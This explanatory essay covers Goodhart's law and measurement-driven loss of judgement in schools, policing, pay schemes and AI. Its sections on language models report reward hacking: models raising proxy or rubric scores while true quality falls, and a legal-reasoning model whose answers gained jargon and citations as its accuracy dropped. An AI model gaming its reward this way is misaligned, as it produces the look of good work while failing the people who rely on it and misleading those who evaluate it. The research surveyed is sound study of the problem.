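# Goodhart's law and human judgement: when AI is optimised for what can be measured

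## What is Goodhart's law, and how could a measure crowd out judgement?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England and made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. Teachers, auditors and computer scientists now apply it far more widely, usually to warn that people who aim at a number may reach it without achieving what it was meant to represent.

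In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends who both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The relative had looked forward to operas and long dinners. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners on days when they had not yet reached their step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided walking mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only one of these for which they had a clear daily figure.

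Something similar could happen to institutions, and AI is a reason to worry that it will. If AI keeps getting better at whatever people can score, schools, research bodies, professions and AI companies may let the scored output replace judgement about everything the score leaves out. The question is how likely that is and whether it would be a loss. It might not be, because there is a strong case that relying on numbers and algorithms often leads to better decisions than unaided human judgement does.

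### From monetary targets to exam results

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, which Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described as troublesome to run. Other countries had similar difficulties. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that central banks wanted to control inflation by managing some quantity that moved with it. They could choose among several definitions of the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one whose relationship with incomes had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the definitions that the banks had picked as targets.

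At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart summed this up by saying "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside based on limited observation, and never expected people to use it seriously.

Part of the pattern he noticed can be explained without anyone changing their behaviour. If a bank picks whichever of several shaky relationships has looked steadiest so far, some of that steadiness was probably luck, which does not carry over. That would explain why the chosen relationship deteriorated most, but not why it would end up worse than those the bank passed over. The usual explanation for that is that people adapt. The Cambridge applied mathematician McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's remark that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so business moves out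 of whatever the authorities are controlling.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example from outside banking. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a related but more rigorous idea. It holds that people respond to a change of policy, so relationships estimated under the old policy can mislead anyone planning the new one. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat more general, because the authority that set the target also wants to see it met. That authority, like any institution that reports on its own performance, may change its behaviour or overlook manipulation it has noticed so that it can announce a success.

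The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, published an argument he had presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He proposed what he called two pessimistic laws: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence. When a central bank's target fails, the bank loses a good gauge, but Campbell argued that the policing or teaching being measured gets worse too.

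Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) accepts that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers are teaching normally and aiming at general competence. But he argues that when the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching. He takes his evidence seriously but admits that most of it is anecdotal.

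The wording that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was tightening a version by Keith Hoskin, who had stated Goodhart's law in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability as the rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that Strathern was writing about exam performance. She argued that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class result, the less that result distinguishes one student from another.

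Strathern's slogan is much stronger than Goodhart's remark. Goodhart described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, whereas Strathern's sentence, read literally, means that every target ruins its measure. Many targets do some good. Nguyen grants that Fitbits seem to get people walking more, and many people buy them for that reason.

### Measures, goals and judgement

A measure, or metric, is a number that people use to report how something is going, such as a test score or a citation count. It becomes a target when somebody rewards people or machines for raising it. Many measures are also proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure, as a test score does for what a pupil has learned. The true goal is what the people concerned want, including the parts that no measure captures. Nguyen, for example, wants exercise to make him feel good in his body and rid him of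 the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop, and a step count captures only a small part of that.

Judgement means weighing all the considerations in a case, including the unmeasured ones, and deciding which matter and how much. People exercising judgement can rely heavily on numbers as proxies and still be able to overrule them. Nguyen imagines wearing a Fitbit for a few months, then asking whether he feels better and keeping the step target, adding to it or dropping it depending on the answer. He also imagines a would-be immigration activist who pays attention to law-school rankings because a prestigious degree brings influence, but weighs prestige against finding a school that teaches activist work.

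Judgement, as defined here, can be wrong even when a person weighs everything, and how often it errs compared with a formula is an empirical question. Crowding out means that people put less effort or attention into judgement, or lose the authority or skill to exercise it, because a measure has taken its place.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart gave no mechanism in his sentence. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, but warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither man stated his law formally.

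Manheim and Garrabrant call the luck problem "regressional Goodhart". A college that admits the top scorers in an entrance exam gets able students, but also some who guessed well or happened to revise the right chapter. The higher the required score, the more the average admitted student's score overstates their ability. This happens even if nobody cheats, and the exam may still be the best guide the college has. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

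In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track holds over the ordinary range but fails at the far end. A wind gauge may be a good guide to storm damage in most weather but read too low at speeds beyond those it was designed for, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate the worst storms. Selecting for extreme values of a measure takes people into the range where they have the least experience of how it behaves.

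Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Steele's wedding rings are one example. Another is a teacher who raises the grades in the mark book without improving the pupils' learning.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. In a well-known story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Campbell's contractors in Texarkana behaved in much the same way.

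How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a person, institution or machine searches for ways to raise the measure. A college choosing among fifty applicants exerts relatively little pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI because it can exert much more.

### Three claims that people run together

John and Shelley's Fitbits presumably went on counting steps quite accurately, and the two of them presumably walked a great deal. If their holiday went wrong, a breakdown in the count was not the reason. People who invoke Goodhart's law often have one of these claims in mind and evidence for another:

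1. The measure stops tracking the true goal.
2. Effort leaves whatever is unmeasured.
3. People stop judging, because they lose the habit, the authority or the skill.

Goodhart's law itself covers only the way a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure. Campbell gives a good example from police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some departments failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, and the researcher who documented this believed that many of the confessions were false. These practices raised the clearance rate without the police solving more crimes.

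Campbell's paper also describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the applicants who most needed help. This could happen even if every placement was genuine and the count was accurate.

People can waste effort on manipulating a measure even when it stays accurate. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting outcomes, like those lenders use to score borrowers, and people who doctor their own data to get a more favourable prediction. A statistician who knows what doctoring costs them can correct the formula so that manipulation no longer biases its predictions. People still doctor their data, at a cost and with no gain, because the formula now corrects for doctoring and anyone who stopped would be marked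 down.

A measure can also crowd out judgement, as law-school rankings show. Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited and talked to people, which helped them work out what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most of them based their choice on the ranking. Nguyen calls this "value capture", in which a simplified and usually numerical version of a person's values takes over their reasoning.

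The schools' administrators were in another position. A school that devoted itself to a poor local community fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so administrators could give way while their own values stayed as they were. They had lost room to act on their judgement. Many of the students had skipped the judging. (Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants, and applicants who post in such places may care more about rankings than those who don't.)

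An organisation can restore authority by changing a rule, and a person can perhaps resume a lapsed habit. Skill is harder to recover, particularly if a profession goes so long without practising it that nobody is left to teach it.

A measure that visibly fails may even protect judgement, because people may rely on it less if they can tell it is failing. Campbell noticed that people in and around Chicago distrusted voting statistics and trusted census figures, although the voting process had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had tried hard to corrupt them, whereas the census had played little part in political decisions until recently. The measure most likely to displace judgement could therefore be a fairly good one, because it gives people little reason to stop and think.

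### The argument about AI, step by step

The argument that AI will crowd out judgement draws on all of these claims, and each of its steps needs evidence of its own.

1. *AI improves fastest at what people can score.* The standard example is code that must pass tests, a verifiable task, meaning one whose result people can check cheaply and reliably. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, wrote that optimising metrics is what most AI approaches do at heart. That is a reason to expect uneven progress. To establish it, someone has to compare progress over the same period on work with and without a reliable score, which means grading the unscored work by hand.

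2. *Institutions give scored output more weight as it becomes cheap.* The evidence would be hiring, funding and grading decisions from before and after AI arrived, ideally alongside similar institutions that did not adopt it. The effect could run the other way. If a machine can write an excellent essay, an essay mark says less about a student, and an examiner might go back to interviews.

3. *Under that pressure the score drifts away from the true goal.* Rising scores fit both real improvement and gaming. Telling them apart takes a second indicator of the goal that nobody earns anything by raising.

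4. *Effort leaves the unscored parts of the work.* Records of time, money and staff would bear on this. A falling share is weak evidence, since AI could save so much time on scored work that the total hours spent on everything else hold steady or grow.

5. *People stop exercising broader judgement.* The most direct test is to take the score away and see how well people decide without it, compared with similar people who never had it. It would also help to know who may overrule the score and how often they do. Asking professionals whether they feel less skilled would not settle much.

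People can stop using their own judgement even when a score stays accurate. For example, a satellite navigation system that is nearly always right gives drivers little reason to learn the roads. So proof that AI systems game their tests, or that a score is accurate, would not show whether people had stopped judging for themselves.

Calling it a loss when a score displaces people's judgement also assumes that the judgement achieved something the score does not. That is easy to believe for a student deciding what kind of lawyer to become, because no ranking contains the answer. It is much less obvious for a doctor predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month.

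## When does optimising a partial measure damage what it leaves out?

A simple model shows how much luck inflates the top scores in a college's entrance exam. Suppose each score is the sum of the applicant's ability, which the college wants to select for, and an unrelated error, both normally distributed around zero with equal spread. On average, half of any high score is then luck, so an applicant who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5 and one who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. The college still does better on average by choosing the higher scorer.

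In general, when the goal and the error both average zero, the expected goal is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. If the error had a third of the variance that ability has, the applicant who scored 3 would have an expected ability of 2.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that, with errors of this kind, the goal must on average keep rising as the score rises. So if results get worse as people push a score up, ordinary noise is not the only cause.

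With ordinary noise, an exam barely predicts which of the top-scoring applicants will do best, because their scores are so close together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the average ability of the people selected still rises as the required score rises. A selective college might notice that exam marks poorly predicted its own students' degree results and wrongly conclude that the exam had been useless.

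### Rare but enormous errors

Things change if errors are occasionally huge. Suppose a funder scores 10,000 grant applications whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The score equals the quality, except that a glitch adds 20 points to ten applications at random. Score and quality correlate at about 0.98, so most people would consider the score an excellent measure. If the funder picks the top hundred applications, their average quality is about 9.5. If it picks only the top ten, it gets the ten with inflated scores, whose average quality is about 5, the same as if it had chosen at random.

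*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses measures with heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In one case, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As selection on the measure gets stricter, the average value of the goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. This happens because a score far higher than the goal alone could produce is nearly all error, so it carries almost no information about the goal.

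If the goal has a heavy tail too, the outcome depends on whether its tail is heavier than that of the measurement error. For example, if the best research is thousands of times more valuable than the average and the errors in measuring it are more modest, the highest scores would be excellent guides to its value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This limit seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because it comes from the case where the goal has a maximum and the error doesn't. In an example where both had heavy tails, the rule put the limit at about one candidate in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four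 million.

So far the errors have fallen on good and bad candidates alike, so at worst picking the top scorers is no better than picking at random. It becomes harmful when the big errors favour bad candidates. If only weak applicants found the funder's glitch, its top ten would be worse than ten picked at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a lower goal value tends to come with a larger error, and the expected goal value falls to its minimum as the score rises. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the fall faster in their example. When the goal and error are normally distributed, a link between them does much less damage, and the expected goal value keeps rising with the score as long as the goal varies more than the error.

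These examples are constructed, so they show what can happen but not how often. The same is true of a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who chose among 100,000 settings of a content-recommendation algorithm. Their measure underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

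Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Cheating in exams seems a likely source, because someone who gets hold of the answers gains far more marks than any lucky guesser, and the weakest candidates have the most to gain.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Effort can shift away from unmeasured work even when the measure is accurate and free of glitches, as in Campbell's employment office. The standard economic model of this shift comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They were thinking partly of a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores.

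Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test covers, and curiosity, which it doesn't. A unit of either is worth 1 to the school, but each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from curiosity because the teacher gets tired. The school's net gain from an extra unit of basic skills is therefore ½, so the best bonus is ½ per unit even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If each extra unit displaced a whole unit of curiosity, the best bonus would be zero. If teaching basic skills instead made it easier to teach curiosity, the best bonus would be more than 1.

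The rule behind these figures is:

best bonus = value of a measured unit − (value of an unmeasured unit × units displaced)

If the test is also noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is smaller still, because the school has to compensate the teacher for an unpredictable income.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result when the worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not which task it goes to. With any bonus, however small, the worker then spends every hour on the task it rewards. Suppose the teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a salary and split them however the school asks. Suppose also that the value of the teaching is the hours on basic skills multiplied by the hours on curiosity. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for basic skills might get the teacher to work 50 hours, but all of them would go to basic skills, so the value would be 50 × 0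 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in any such job, if the work is worth nothing without its unmeasured part, a flat wage is the best of the simple pay schemes they consider.

Weak incentives are therefore best when the unmeasured work matters a lot, competes with the measured work for the same hours, and would be done reasonably well by people on a salary anyway. The last condition matters because if teachers on flat pay did almost nothing, a school would have little to lose by paying for test scores.

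Some business practices fit the model. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to who owns the restaurant. A salaried manager on commission could boost this year's sales by neglecting assets that belong to the company, whereas a franchisee who did so would bear the loss. Other explanations are possible, but theories that consider only one task don't easily explain why fixed pay is so common.

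They also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. An organisation that gave its easily measured work to AI and left the rest to salaried people would be more or less following this advice. The advice works only if the tasks can be fully separated, which may not be possible in teaching, for example, where a teacher may need to teach a child to read to find out what the child is curious about.

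### What happens when the optimiser never stops

A teacher gets tired, which limits how far the neglect can go. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when a machine keeps going until it can't raise its proxy any further.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people always want more of each. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy counts some of the features and omits at least one. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state.

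The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser has finished and some omitted feature is still above its floor. The optimiser could lower that feature slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the optimiser had not finished.

The proof assumes that a cut in any feature can be converted into a gain in any other. That is often true of time and money, but it is less plausible when the unmeasured good comes with the measured one. Someone who walks 10,000 steps a day gets some fitness from them, and can't give up that fitness to get more steps. The proof also assumes that the proxy score never levels off as what it counts increases, so it doesn't cover a target that people can meet and then forget about.

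Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that having every omitted feature at its floor needn't be bad. The omitted features might matter very little, or the floors might be quite high. To show when neglect causes damage, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Utility here means how good the state of the world is, counting everything. Compactness requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or makes things worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if Compactness holds and the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

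They illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four features the proxy includes.

### Starting points and floors

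The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Compactness is the wrong condition. The paper's example has two goods, say happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can go below zero. Utility is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The proxy is x alone.

Maximising x pushes y down to zero. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and utility are both about 4.25. This is a serious loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but people end up slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

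The model doesn't specify the route, but it is natural to suppose that the optimiser uses up spare resources before it takes anything from y. The utilities are then:

| Start | At the start | When spare resources run out | When x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), x can rise to 4 without lowering y. Raising x by the last quarter of a point then lowers y by two points. Someone who compared only the start with the finish would call the project a modest success and miss that most of the gain was later lost.

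The floor on y matters at least as much as the starting point. If y could fall to −10, maximising x would raise x only to about 4.32, and utility would be about −5.7. If y could not fall below 2, the optimiser would stop at (4, 2) with a utility of 6, which is no lower than at either starting point. A school that guarantees a fixed number of music lessons is trying to set such a floor, although a head under enough pressure can keep the lessons on the timetable and let their quality fall.

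Compactness holds in this example from every starting point, so it can't distinguish the case where maximising x did harm from the case where it did a little good. Neth also objects that Compactness excludes too much. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can plainly do damage in such a world.

Neth offers two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
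- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy never produces the best outcome, though it might still improve on the present. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

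Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that cared only about its number of publications could do well for a while by publishing more, but if its papers lost all significance, no number of them would make up for that.

Actual Balance is a much clearer condition than Compactness, but it nearly assumes the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the omitted features end up at their floors, and Actual Balance is the claim that this would be worse than the present. Anyone applying the argument to a real school or hospital has to establish that claim for that institution. A hospital where careless hygiene is killing patients may be far from balanced, and it could work very hard to lower its infection rate before it lost anything comparable to the gain.

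A proxy can be dangerous even if it omits nothing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider any fixed objective about outcomes that only approximates what its designers want. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing such an objective would have catastrophic results, unless the designers had supplied an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. As with Actual Balance, a lot depends on how good things are already, and they have in mind a present far better than what a powerful optimiser would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

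### The curves in language models

AI developers face this problem when they train chatbots. They often use a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when training pushes that score up.

Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its scores "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training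 adjusts the language model itself to produce answers the proxy scores highly.

Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The coefficient α gives the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. The gold score peaks when d reaches α/2β, and by α/β the gain is gone. The curve for reinforcement learning has log d in place of the second d, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000.

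Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A larger language model made little difference, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments covered only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for noise, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall.

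The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect any gap between that model's scores and what people wanted. Such a gap would be a further source of over-optimisation.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran thousands of simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. The true reward rose to a peak and then fell in 19.3% of the simulations.

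In their geometric explanation, the possible ways of behaving form a many-sided solid, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too. When training reaches a wall of the solid, it has to move along that wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the less likely this is.

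The true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified conditions for each of these patterns. The paper also gives an example of a harmless error, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no damage.

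The familiar curve still appears in newer systems, though. Many developers now score answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a model trained this way on medical questions unlike those in its training. The model's gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

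The damage can also start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on a small set of test questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, it had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

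The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. It also reports that methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model deteriorate in a similar way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps after every update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up much better. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the reasons behind a score contain information that the score leaves out.

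### What the models leave out

The theorems about omitted features describe where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there, and most institutions never get near that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have one result about the short run, which is that small increases in the proxy improve things overall if the proxy consists of the features that matter most at the moment and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A school whose test scores have risen for five years could still be improving overall or could be well past its peak, and we can't tell which from the theorems.

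The main results also leave out uncertainty. Neth mostly sets it aside, but points out that people may struggle to tell whether the true goal is going up or down, because the effects of optimising a proxy can be slow to appear and hard to separate from other causes. Karwowski and colleagues designed a cautious rule that stops training before the true reward can fall, given a limit on how far the proxy might be from the true reward. The rule always prevented the fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment.

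Strategic behaviour gets little attention outside economics. The applicants in the score-plus-error model don't respond to being scored, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser faces no rivals or critics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to pay but, in their main results, doesn't fake the measure. People in Hennessy and Goodhart's model do. Adding other people could make the damage worse, because they would look for the errors that benefit them most. It could also limit the damage, since parents who see a school neglecting everything except the test can complain or move their children.

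Finally, all these models treat the true goal as fixed. The gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment stayed the same however far training pushed the proxy, and a teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can neglect curiosity for ten years and still know how to teach it. The models can explain how a measure stops tracking its goal and why people shift effort away from unmeasured work, but they cannot represent people gradually forgetting what else they cared about or losing the skill to pursue it.

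## Why do people follow the number instead of their own judgement?

Someone who games a measure knows that it no longer reflects the goal. A police officer who put off recording a burglary until someone had confessed to it did not believe that the police were solving more crimes. John and Shelley, by contrast, were not trying to deceive anyone when they turned down the opera to get their steps in. They seem to have sincerely based their decision on the step count.

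Psychologists, accounting researchers and philosophers explain this in different ways. People may give numbers extra weight because they are easy to compare, forget that a measure only stands in for something else, or adopt an institution's measure as a value of their own. Officials may follow a number they don't especially believe in because it is easier to defend than their own opinion.

### Numbers are easier to compare

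Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, asked 1,000 people to choose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had a rating of 5, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had a rating of 3. Half saw the prices in figures and the ratings as rows of stars, and the other half saw the ratings in figures and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew the range of possible prices and ratings, so both groups could work out the same facts. Hotel Luxe attracted 51.6% of those who saw the ratings in figures, but only 33.0% of those who saw the prices in figures.

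Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". People facing a trade-off lean towards the option that does better on whichever side comes as a number. The researchers ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants, and preregistered them all, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. By their count, 20 showed the effect and the other tested a rival explanation. These are six of the results:

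| Choice | Option | Share choosing it when its stronger side was in numbers | Share choosing it when its weaker side was in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference venue | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Paid hiring task | Better at one game, worse at another | 66.5% | 54.5% |
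| Charity, in person | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, national sample | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

One weakness of the hotel study is that a row of cash symbols may make a $300 difference look small. The intern study avoids this by using letter grades, which most people know as well as they know percentages. In the conference study, participants could see a key that matched each description to a number, such as 5 for "excellent" and 3 for "moderate".

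In another experiment, numbers distorted people's choices only when they were mixed with words. The 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the firm. When both likelihoods were in words, 32.7% chose the one more likely to advance, and when both were in numbers, 27.9% did, a difference that could be chance. But when only the likelihood of advancement was in numbers, the share rose to 44.2%, and when only the likelihood of staying was, it fell to 21.8%. Many real decisions also mix numbers with words. Chang and colleagues mention cancer treatment, where life expectancy is naturally expressed as a number and quality of life is not.

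Choosing the cheaper hotel is not a mistake, but the paid hiring task had a better answer, which makes it more revealing. Participants hired one of two real workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had got right. Before choosing, they saw the workers' scores in two other games, one shown as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The "Math Game" score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants who saw it only as a bar gave it less weight and earned about 6% less than those who saw it as a number. Favouring the number therefore helps when it is the more informative score.

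In the charity studies, participants decided which of two environmental organisations would get a real dollar. The researchers also tried this with people recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts, but got only 236 of the 1,000 they wanted. The difference was in the same direction, at 48.3% against 35.6%, but fell just short of statistical significance.

Chang and colleagues think the main cause is comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to judge the difference between two things. It is easy to see that 90 is 20 more than 70, but comparing "highly likely" with "likely" takes more thought. To test this, they asked people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan if benefit was given in numbers, and 75.0% did if efficiency was given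 in numbers. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, with 72.7% choosing the more beneficial plan if benefit was in numbers and 78.4% if efficiency was.

People who said they were comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect. Scores on a short numeracy test made no detectable difference, so confidence with numbers may matter more than skill.

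A rival explanation is that people assume something must be important if somebody measured it. Chang and colleagues tested this by showing people a choice of restaurants and asking whether cost or travel time mattered more. Cost mattered more to 72.4% of those who saw cost in numbers and 76.4% of those who saw travel time in numbers, so putting cost in numbers did not make it seem more important. Yet in the same scenario, switching which of the two was shown in numbers had changed people's choices by about 26 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether people trust numbers more, which could still be part of the explanation.

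The participants made quick, one-off choices for small or imaginary stakes and had no special knowledge of the subject. The shifts in the table range from 12 to 30 percentage points, so the format probably made no difference to most participants. An experienced recruiter might be less easily swayed by a number, but years of reading scores could also make a recruiter more comfortable with them and so more easily swayed.

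### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In quantification fixation, people trade off two things they know are different, whereas in surrogation they stop distinguishing a measure from what it is meant to measure. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may start to treat the score on a customer survey as if it were satisfaction.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation*. They explain it using an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Someone asked whether customers are satisfied, for example, might answer with the survey score. This happens when the easy answer comes readily to mind and the person has no particular reason to reject it.

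Choi and colleagues predicted that people would surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself, more when their pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler write in the NZ Herald that this is probably because people who see several measures together realise that none of them captures the whole strategy.

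Participants in the experiments kept favouring the measure after the payment for it had stopped, and even when doing so cost them money. Financial self-interest alone therefore does not explain their behaviour.

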